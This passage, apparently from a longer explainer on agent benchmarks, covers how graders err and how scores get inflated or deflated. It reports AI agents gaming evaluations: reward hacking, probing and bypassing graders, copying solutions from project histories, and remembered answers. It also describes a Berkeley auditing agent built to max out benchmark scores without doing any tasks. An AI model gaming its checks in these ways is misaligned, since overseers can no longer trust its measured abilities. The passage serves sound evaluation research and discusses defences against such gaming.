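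The 0.95 threshold is generous in that a model can pass a task without fully completing it. Grok 4.5, the strongest model, passed 13 tasks but fully completed only 9 of them. Ten of the 17 models fully completed no tasks.

Subgoal scores also helped show how runs failed. Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs, although their overall results contain 732. In 79% of the 660, time ran out while the agent was still working. Models' average scores on these runs were only 0.10 to 0.35, so a few more minutes would probably not have been enough to complete most of them.

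In 14 other runs, the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75. Li and colleagues attribute these "false finishes" to agents checking their own work poorly. That is plausible, but seven of the 14 came from different models on the same legal task, all with scores between 0.80 and 0.87. So many models missing the last part of one task is also a reason to check whether its hidden criteria are fair.

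A partial score means different things in these tasks. In one, the agent plays chess against a program stronger than any person, and its score depends on how long it survives before checkmate, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the agent has done half of a useful job. The benchmark's average score is a reasonable measure of progress between models, but it would be misleading to read it as the share of work completed.

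### Step scores in LongCLI-Bench

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 programming projects that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that existing functions still work. An agent must pass every test in both sets to pass a project, but each set also has a step score, the percentage of its steps completed.

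Claude Opus 4.6 met 50.7% of the new requirements by step score and passed 16.7% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Feng and colleagues report that most tasks stall below 30% completion and conclude that agents often fail early. But in their detailed results, more than half of the runs fell below 30% for only four of the nine combinations of model and harness. For Opus 4.6, 38.3% of runs did. A low step score also doesn't prove that an agent failed early, because the tests don't necessarily follow the order in which the agent worked.

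Pass rate and step score are more informative together. When people gave Opus 4.6 a plan for each project, without any code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, while its step score on new requirements rose only from 50.7% to 65.4%. Since every passing run has a step score of 100%, the average for the failing runs must have fallen from about 41% to 17%. The plan apparently helped the agent finish many projects it would otherwise have left half done, but did little for the hardest ones.

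The step score was the misleading measure of damage to existing functions. By that score, all nine combinations kept at least 98.4% of existing functions working, but between 12% and 30% of their runs failed at least one of the tests for them. An agent that changed nothing would pass all of these tests, since the original project already does. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke something least often, and it also met the fewest new requirements.

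## Graders and how often they are wrong

Even with a sound rubric, a grader can misjudge whether the work meets a criterion and give the wrong score. How often this happens depends partly on what the grader can see.

### What each kind of grader can see

Suppose that the rubric for the training budget also requires the total to be a formula, so that it updates when a price changes, and requires the agent to have sent the email. Four kinds of grader would have different evidence:

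| Grader | What it reads | Is the total a formula? | Did the agent send the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Whatever its designer specified | Can read the formula if the designer specified the right cell | Can look in the mail program's database |
| Model judge with the transcript | The record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results | Has the command that wrote the cell, but not the finished workbook | Has the call that sent the email |
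| Model judge with extracted contents | Text taken from the files that changed | May have only a number, because extraction can drop formulas | May have nothing, if sending the email left no file |
| Judging agent | The files and programs themselves | Can open the workbook and read the formula | Can search the sent mail |

A script grades the same work the same way every time, but it can't judge whether a slide looks professional. A judging agent is more flexible, but it may open the wrong file or stop looking too soon. It also needs restrictions so it can't change the work it is grading.

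### Testing a grader against people

To test a grader, researchers have people apply the same criteria to the same work and compare the verdicts. The most detailed test for agents is in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as valuing a company or preparing a client presentation. The tasks took bankers 5 hours on average and up to 21. Experienced bankers wrote the rubrics, which average 150 criteria. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 58% of the weighted criteria. In 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, bankers never called a deliverable ready to send unchanged.

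Some of the same researchers then built a test for graders, BankerVerifierBench, which they released in November 2026. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, drew 24 of the tasks at random and used one run of each, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. Two bankers independently judged the work against all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The researchers' own grader, a judging agent called Gandalf, gave these verdicts when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over three passes:

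| | People: met | People: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf: met | 1,522 | 115 | 1,637 |
| Gandalf: unmet | 111 | 716 | 827 |
| **Total** | **1,633** | **831** | **2,464** |

*Raw agreement* is the share of verdicts that match, (1,522 + 716) / 2,464 = 90.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people marked 66.3% of the criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would match them on 66.3% of the criteria and never catch a fault.

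*Cohen's kappa*, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Li and colleagues reported for AgencyBench, is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if both sides kept their totals but gave their verdicts at random. For Gandalf, *pₑ* is 0.663 × 0.664 + 0.337 × 0.336 = 0.553, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.79. The grader that always answers "met" has a kappa of 0, because its raw agreement equals *pₑ*. The two bankers agreed with each other on 92.1% of the criteria, which gives a kappa of 0.82.

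*F1 on unmet criteria* measures how well a grader finds faults. It combines precision, the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are right (716 / 827 = 86.6%), with recall, the share of truly unmet criteria that it catches (716 / 831 = 86.2%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.864.

A grader that always answers "met" scores 0. One that always answers "unmet" scores 0.504 here, so a middling F1 may mean very little.

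Both measures depend on how many criteria the work meets. If Gandalf kept the same error rates on work that met 95% of its criteria, its kappa would fall to about 0.51. So AgencyBench's kappa of 0.93 doesn't show that its judges are better than Gandalf or the two bankers.

Claims that a grader is as reliable as a person also need care. In an earlier test on 13 tasks and 1,356 criteria, Lau and colleagues found that their grader agreed with the bankers' settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, while two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because settled verdicts contain fewer mistakes than one banker's. The two bankers agreed with the settled verdicts 90.9% and 85.8% of the time, so the grader was between them. This comparison slightly favours the bankers, because the settled verdicts were partly their own.

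### Four graders on the same banking work

Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three existing graders. They also tested all four on 24 personal tasks, such as managing a calendar and contacting people, with 396 criteria. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model behind each grader:

| Grader | Kind | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost of grading the banking tasks |
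|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Judging agent that chooses its own steps | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Model judge with extracted contents | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Model judge with the transcript | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Judging agent with a fixed order of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 and Archipelago had 0.852, a difference that could be chance. But Archipelago cost almost five times as much. Gandalf opens the files once and grades about half of a rubric in one session, whereas Archipelago and AutoRubric make a separate request for every criterion. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task because it sent the whole transcript again with each request.

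Seeing the files matters less for banking than one might expect. AutoRubric never opens a deliverable, yet it made only slightly more errors than Gandalf, probably because the transcript includes the code that wrote the spreadsheets. Agent-as-a-Judge can open files and made the most errors. The error rates also differ by type of criterion:

| What the criterion checks | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
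|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| A calculation is correct | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Dates and periods are in order | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Disclosures and arguments are sound | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Values agree across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Layout and style meet the specification | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

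All four graders have trouble with layout and with tracing a value from one file to another. Agents often make mistakes in these areas too, so a total score may be least reliable where a client most needs it.

Archipelago is weak on the personal tasks, where it rejected half of the criteria that people had marked as met. Many of those criteria concern what the agent did with its tools, such as whether it sent a message, and the extracted contents often don't include evidence of these actions.

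A grader's F1 also depends on the model it runs on. Gandalf's ranged from 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 but Archipelago scored only 0.765, mainly because it became much too strict.

Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf after studying an earlier version of the same banking rubrics, which may have given it an advantage. But RewardKit, a judging agent that another team developed separately, did about as well with three of four GPT models and cost 24% to 44% less. This makes it more likely that the general approach works, and not just one team's version of it. The graded work came from two fairly weak models that averaged 25.5 tool calls per run, so graders might make different errors on longer runs by stronger agents.

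### Research reports and coding transcripts

RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tests model judges that have to work from text alone. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and 843 for coding runs, whose transcripts average about 49,000. Two groups of people judged every criterion, which took about 500 hours, and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81).

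The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that always answers "met" gets 50%, although its raw accuracy on the coding criteria would be 83%.

| | Best judge | Balanced accuracy | Average of the two human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

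The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a trained group of people. But Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges probably do worse on unfiltered rubrics.

Some errors came from accepting partial evidence, and others from adding requirements. In a simplified example of the first kind, the criterion is that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refuses to show a secret key but explains that a hidden rule forbids it. The judge approves the refusal and overlooks that the explanation revealed the rule.

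The judges' strictness also varied with the kind of work. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding but more lenient on research, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict about facts and formatting in research. These two judges and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared few errors, with an average overlap of 16% on research and 21% on coding. A panel of different models could therefore correct many of the mistakes a single judge makes.

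Asking one judge repeatedly helps less, because a majority vote improves accuracy only on criteria the judge usually gets right. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a criterion, the majority of three independent votes is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. When Peng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on coding, taking the majority of nine votes corrected most of its occasional errors, but on the one-fifth of criteria it usually got wrong, the majority was always wrong.

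Every judge tested did worse when it graded four or five coding criteria in one request, often by more than ten percentage points. Gandalf did slightly better with 16 criteria per session than with four, perhaps because it could return to the files for each one. But the coding test used only a fifth of the criteria, and with the usual mix of verdicts only about 29 of those would be unmet, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain.

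### Credit for empty answers

Some mistakes by model judges are much cruder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, and a Qwen model judged all or part of 4,096 runs. Fixed rules flagged 182 runs that had received credit despite weak evidence of work. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the transcripts and final files of these runs and found that 143 of the scores had no support:

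| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer in its rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but never ran | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one run, the agent had to save to a file the name of the disease that killed an author. It put the correct answer in text that looked like a command to write a file, but no file existed. The judge still gave full credit, though a simple script could have caught the missing file. In another run, the agent reported no anomalies in a table, and the judge credited it with finding the two listed in the reference answer. The agents were not necessarily trying to deceive the judge.

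These 143 runs are 3.5% of those judged, and 124 of them came from the 12 models the researchers ran on their own machine. The errors therefore mostly inflated the scores of weaker agents. The true error rate is probably higher, because the audit checked only positive scores that its rules had flagged and so couldn't find good work that the judge had rejected.

Experts also scored 100 of the judged runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.098, and the audited scores by 0.049. This is a reduction of 0.049, but resetting 3.5% of the scores to zero could reduce the average error by at most 0.035 in a representative sample. The 100 runs therefore probably included a disproportionate number of faulty ones, and the audit's benefit across the whole benchmark is likely smaller.

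### How wrong verdicts move a score

Let *s* be the true share of criteria met. The true-positive rate is the share of met criteria that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly accepts. With equal weights, the expected score is

observed score = *s* × (true-positive rate) + (1 − *s*) × (false-positive rate).

In the earlier test by Lau and colleagues, the grader marked as met 93.3% of the criteria that the agent had met and 18.6% of those it had not. An agent that met half of the criteria would therefore score about 56% (0.5 × 93.3% + 0.5 × 18.6%), which is six points too high.

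Grader errors also shrink the differences between agents. At these rates, a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as about 7.5 points, because each extra criterion met raises the expected score by only 93.3% − 18.6% = 74.7% of its value. The order of the agents would stay the same on average if the grader's error rates were the same for all of them.

Two graders can have nearly the same F1 and still give very different scores. On the banking work, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol was far stricter. It wrongly accepted about 22 unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 266 met ones, compared with 115 and 111 for Gemini 3 Flash. Applying each model's error rates to other levels of performance gives these scores:

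| True share met | Score with Gemini 3 Flash | Score with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.6% | 27.0% |
| 66.3% (the actual work) | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| 90% | 85.2% | 75.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash gives almost exactly the right total for the actual work because the points it wrongly awards and wrongly withholds cancel out. They no longer cancel out when the agents are better or worse. Changing the model behind a grader could therefore lower every agent's score by about ten points, and readers might mistake the drop for a harder benchmark or weaker agents.

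If a benchmark publishes both of its grader's error rates, readers can estimate the true share of tasks completed correctly as (observed score − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). This works only if the rates also apply to the agent being graded. Rates measured on Gemini 2.5 Pro's spreadsheets may not apply to those of a much stronger model, whose remaining faults are harder to spot.

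### One wrong verdict in a hundred

Full completion is much more sensitive to grading errors than a partial score is. Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria and the grader judges each correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. Under full completion, the grader would fail a flawless deliverable 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). It would make two errors on average, which would change a partial score by at most two points.

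The opposite mistake is rare. To wrongly pass a deliverable with one unmet criterion, the grader would have to miss that fault and judge the other 99 criteria correctly, which has a probability of about 0.3%. Random grading errors therefore make full-completion rates too low on long rubrics.

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepts 93.2% of met criteria. If its errors were independent, a flawless deliverable with 100 criteria would pass all of them less than once in 1,000 attempts. The errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads one sheet may get several criteria wrong at once. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer deliverables and more flawless ones would pass, but a full-completion rate based on such a grader would still be hard to trust.

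Making only the essential criteria decisive reduces the problem. *sudo L7* has about six decisive criteria per task, so a grader that is right on 98% of criteria would judge all six correctly about 89% of the time. In BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Some of these failures may be grading errors, but the bankers also rated the work poorly, so grading errors probably don't explain most of the failures.

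### Whether judges favour their own family

AgencyBench's results couldn't show whether its judges favoured their own model families. The clearest evidence of this bias comes from studies of single answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on instruction-following and programming problems where a program could verify each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the answer was their own. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

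Hiding the models' identities doesn't seem to do much to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding identities removed only about 8% of this effect. The comparison with outside judges is needed because a judge's high scores for its own model family don't establish bias by themselves. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains, that family's answers may really be better.

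The bias may not change a benchmark's conclusions. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, compared individual judges' results with a panel's. The models' relative results stayed about the same, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

There is much less evidence from agents' work. BankerToolBench's grader runs on a Gemini model, yet two GPT models came first and second, so any favouritism was too weak to put a Gemini model first. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 53.6%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 53.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 52.3%, so a small bias could have decided their order. If the grader's false-positive rate were 50% higher for Gemini's work (27.9% instead of 18.6%), an agent that actually met half of the criteria would gain almost five points. Subtracting that gain would move Gemini 3.1 Pro to fifth.

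Bankers also compared pairs of deliverables without knowing which model had made them. When they had an overall preference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it matched the higher score 76% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores were much further apart, it matched 98% of the time. Large differences in score evidently reflect something bankers notice. Neither comparison included a Gemini model, so they can't show whether the grader favours models from its own family.

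BankerVerifierBench could be used to test directly whether Gemini judges favour Gemini's work, because its data are public and half of the work came from a Gemini model. Researchers could measure how often Gemini judges mark unmet criteria as met in Gemini's work and in GLM-5's, then do the same with GPT judges. If only the Gemini judges were more lenient towards Gemini's work, differences in the quality of the work probably wouldn't explain it.

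## Credit for work not done, and good work marked wrong

A grader can apply every criterion as written and still give the wrong score. The agent may have earned credit without doing the work, or the designers may have made a mistake in the task. A more careful grader would not remove these errors.

### Four causes of a false score

Suppose that an agent has to repair a payroll program that sometimes prints a wrong total, and that a script then runs ten tests. The score can be false for four reasons:

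| Cause | In the payroll task | Effect on the score | Ways to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent makes the program return the ten expected totals without calculating them | Too high | New test cases; review of the agent's actions |
| Answer seen in training (contamination) | The model remembers the published repair | Too high | Asking the model for details that only the published solution contains |
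| Answer found during the run | The agent finds the published repair online or in a leftover file | Too high | Logs of what the agent opened; reruns without access |
| Faulty task or test | A test requires a function name that the request never mentions | Too low, or too high if the tests overlook faults | People re-examine both failed and passed work |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts, with or without intent to deceive. Contamination is hard to rule out, because a model that can't recite a solution may still have learned something useful from seeing it in training.

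### Recorded failures that were wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Runs | Agent really failed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
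|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, first version | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

The verdict was wrong in 23 runs, or 15.3%. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data.

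If these rates held for an agent with 40 recorded passes in 100 tasks, about 6 of its 60 recorded failures would be correct work marked wrong, and 3 would come from broken tasks. The agent would then have completed about 48% of the working tasks. But this assumes that all 40 passes were right, and Dong and colleagues examined only failures. They also didn't recalculate any agent's score, so we can't tell from the audit whether rankings would change.

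The 15.3% figure is uncertain. On the 104 runs that all four raters labelled, the share that each rater considered wrongly failed or broken ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks by reliability.

### A scoring fault that changed the leaders

Faulty scoring can also inflate results. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, rescored 4,320 conversations from τ-bench's shop tasks. The scoring function produces the correct database for its comparison by resetting the shop's records and carrying out the reference actions, then leaves that database in place.

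This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, which uses the agent's database from before the reset. But Chen's harness scored each conversation a second time after it ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database to correct the scores. This changed 1,244 verdicts, all from pass to fail.

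| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |
| **All** | **94.3%** | **65.5%** | | |

The fault hid only mistakes in the database, so it most helped the agents that failed mainly through such mistakes. DeepSeek's original 0.3-point lead could easily have been due to chance, but its corrected 8.8-point deficit to Qwen3.7-Plus probably isn't. The top two agents are still too close to rank.

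Chen planted defects in scoring functions to test whether routine checks would catch such faults. A set of eight checks caught 54 of 57 distinguishable cases. None detected that τ-bench accepts a required number even when it appears only as part of a longer one, so an agent that told Mei Davis she would save $154.04 could get credit for the correct $54.04.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

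OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

One reason was that many hard problems were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't include.

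The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and the other problems were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

The other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions come from public software projects that AI developers also use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

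The two faults also interact, because a test that requires a name the problem doesn't mention will usually fail a programmer who solves the problem independently, but may pass a model that remembers the original code. The remaining problems therefore partly tested memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned that a required setting had appeared in a later version of the software.

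OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Agents with a human reviewer put the figure at 27.4%, and engineers put it at 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the other tasks.

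If no model could pass the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On others, models may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements. Counting broken tasks is therefore not enough to determine whether a score is too high or too low.

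Agents could also find answers to SWE-Bench Pro problems. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An earlier model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but took about a quarter of its correct answers from such records. Its score would have been about 61% if it had otherwise failed all of those problems.

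### What exploits could earn, and what agents tried

That figure for IQuest-Coder comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, they describe an auditing agent they built that reads a benchmark's code, looks for weaknesses and tries to get the highest score without doing any tasks. It may use only actions available to an agent in a normal run. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and the first OSWorld.

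The audit found 219 weaknesses. In some cases the agent and the grader shared an environment, and in others the agent could access the answers or alter material that the grader trusted. Most weaknesses affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. An earlier checklist audit had similar results. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reported that seven of ten popular benchmarks contained shortcuts or impossible tasks.

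The Berkeley result shows what an attacker could do by studying the grader's code in advance under instructions to cheat. Ordinary agents don't do this, so the result doesn't show that published scores are false. Estimating how often ordinary agents take shortcuts requires records of normal runs.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large software tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs. A model judge read the record of each run and found at least one suspicious action, such as probing the grader, in 13.8% of them. In 132 runs (10.2%), the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader, and none of these runs earned credit. The rate of clear attempts ranged from 0% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

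In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found far fewer attempts among newer models. They ran 14 models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Model reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked each run the reviewers flagged as an attempt. Only 38 runs (1.3%) contained one. Eight of these had earned some credit. Removing that credit lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks.

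Comparing the two rates doesn't cleanly measure improvement over time, because the tasks, models and definitions of an attempt all differ. But both studies suggest that good defences can keep exploits from having much effect on the results. Neither shows that the effect is small on benchmarks with weaker defences.

Training may also affect how often models exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with further reinforcement learning, though one pair of models can't establish a general effect. The survey recommends that reports of reward hacking give the number of runs, the rule for identifying an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after designers close the loophole.

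### Why long workflows change the risk

An agent that works for hours with a command line and internet access may come across test files or published solutions, while one that answers a single question has little chance to discover how the grader works. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of finding and using a shortcut at each call, it would do so in about 2% of runs with 20 calls and 39% of runs with 500.

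The risk that an agent will exploit its environment changes over time and depends on what the agent has already done. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play ten word-guessing games in a row in an environment that contained a hidden solution. The models often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. *BenchShield* (2026) also found that exploits usually began in the middle of a run. A short test could miss this behaviour.

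Difficulty also contributes to exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models that never exploited its standard tasks exploited harder versions, where an honest solution takes more effort. Length alone doesn't make exploits common, though, since OWE-Bench's very long runs contained few.

Longer work also increases the risk of rejecting good results. An agent can complete an office workflow in many orders, with different tools and file layouts, so the designers have to anticipate every acceptable result, and each additional check could exclude one. Even on the short tasks of the first OSWorld, the scripts rejected valid alternatives in 8 of the 57 recorded failures.

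People are also less likely to notice either kind of error. The models in SWE-Marathon wrote about 193 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 per run. At 0.75 words per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than seven hours per run and nearly 10,000 hours in total. That excludes the tool results, which a reviewer would also have to read to understand what happened.

### Defences and their costs

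**Hidden tests** expose solutions that work only on the cases the agent could see. In OWE-Bench, final work scored 18 points higher on average on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. The gap was 12 points excluding two tasks whose visible data deliberately came from a different setting. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and grading on visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Most of the gap doesn't come from cheating, since an honest engineer can also fit a solution too closely to the available examples.

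Hidden tests can also check for requirements that the instructions don't state, the fault that damaged SWE-bench Verified. Desai and colleagues point out that without visible tests, the instructions for a long task may have to be unnaturally detailed. Most of their tasks therefore have visible tests for development and stricter hidden tests for scoring. They also confirm that a human-written solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. The second check is useful because *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent can pass tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing.

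**Separate grading** keeps the agent away from the checks. OWE-Bench takes only the files the task requires and tests them on an isolated machine with a clean copy of the checking code. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. This method suits programs and designs better than office work, where the result may be a booking or a sent email that exists only in the environment the agent used.

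Separation is also hard to add later. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the ten benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working. But the auditing agent found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% in those four, and to zero in two of them. Testing the repairs only against the original exploits would have made the other six benchmarks look much safer than they were.

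**Transcript review** can catch exploits that pass every test, but its error rate is often unknown. The SWE-Marathon audit could find only exploits that left a trace in the record or triggered an alarm, so "none of 132" leaves out any successful exploit that did neither. Reviewers also have to examine the model's actions, not just its stated reasoning, because 28% of exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* came without an explicit rationale.

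The records must also be complete and accurate. The two model judges used by Dong and colleagues found 14 and 10 cases of wrongly rejected work when they had screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. Chen cites an audit of a public archive of τ-bench airline runs in which 65% of the records had the reference actions added at the end. In 58 of these records, a complete correct solution appeared although the agent had made no tool calls.

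**Renewing tasks** reduces contamination, but good new tasks are hard to produce. About 400 proposed tasks for OWE-Bench passed its automatic checks, and only 26 entered the benchmark, each approved by three human reviewers. New tasks can also introduce new faults, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro. Renewing tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports that one update changed most of that benchmark's tasks and later revisions changed another 10% of the instructions.

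Restricting internet access helps stop agents from finding answers during a run, but it can also remove part of the job. OWE-Bench lets agents search a saved copy of the web from October 1, 2026, but not download code or data. Five models did every task with and without this search, and their average reward differed by only 0.003 between the two conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, so published answers evidently gave them little help. When searching the live web is part of the work, Dong and colleagues recommend dating the tasks and logging the sources that agents retrieve.

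### When an agent edits the file directly

Suppose a task is to lower a price in a spreadsheet, and its designers expect the agent to open the spreadsheet program and click on the cell. The agent instead changes the file with a short script, and the result is correct. Whether it deserves credit depends on the request and on how people use the score.

Epoch AI found that about 15% of tasks in the original OSWorld need only a command line, and that scripts can replace much of the intended clicking in another 30%. An agent could therefore score up to about 45% with little skill at using graphical programs. Agents used similar workarounds in OSWorld 2.0.

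If the request asks only for a corrected file, the script is a legitimate method, and an employer might prefer it because it is faster. Calling it reward hacking would penalise the agent for breaking a rule nobody gave it. But if the benchmark's makers present the score as a measure of skill with graphical programs, that description is wrong even though the agent did the task.

The direct edit is a failure if the method matters to the result. A company may require staff to change prices through a form because the form notifies a manager and keeps a record. An agent that edits the underlying file skips both but would still pass a check of the final price. Dong and colleagues argue that a checker should test exactly what the request states, so a required method needs its own check. They cite *WeaveBench* (2026) as a benchmark that inspects screenshots and action records along with the deliverable.

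Designers could also run the same tasks with and without access to scripts and report both scores. The score with scripts would be the better guide for employers who allow them, while the score without scripts would suit workplaces where the agent can reach the company's systems only through the screen.

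## What the model, the harness, the budget and chance each contribute

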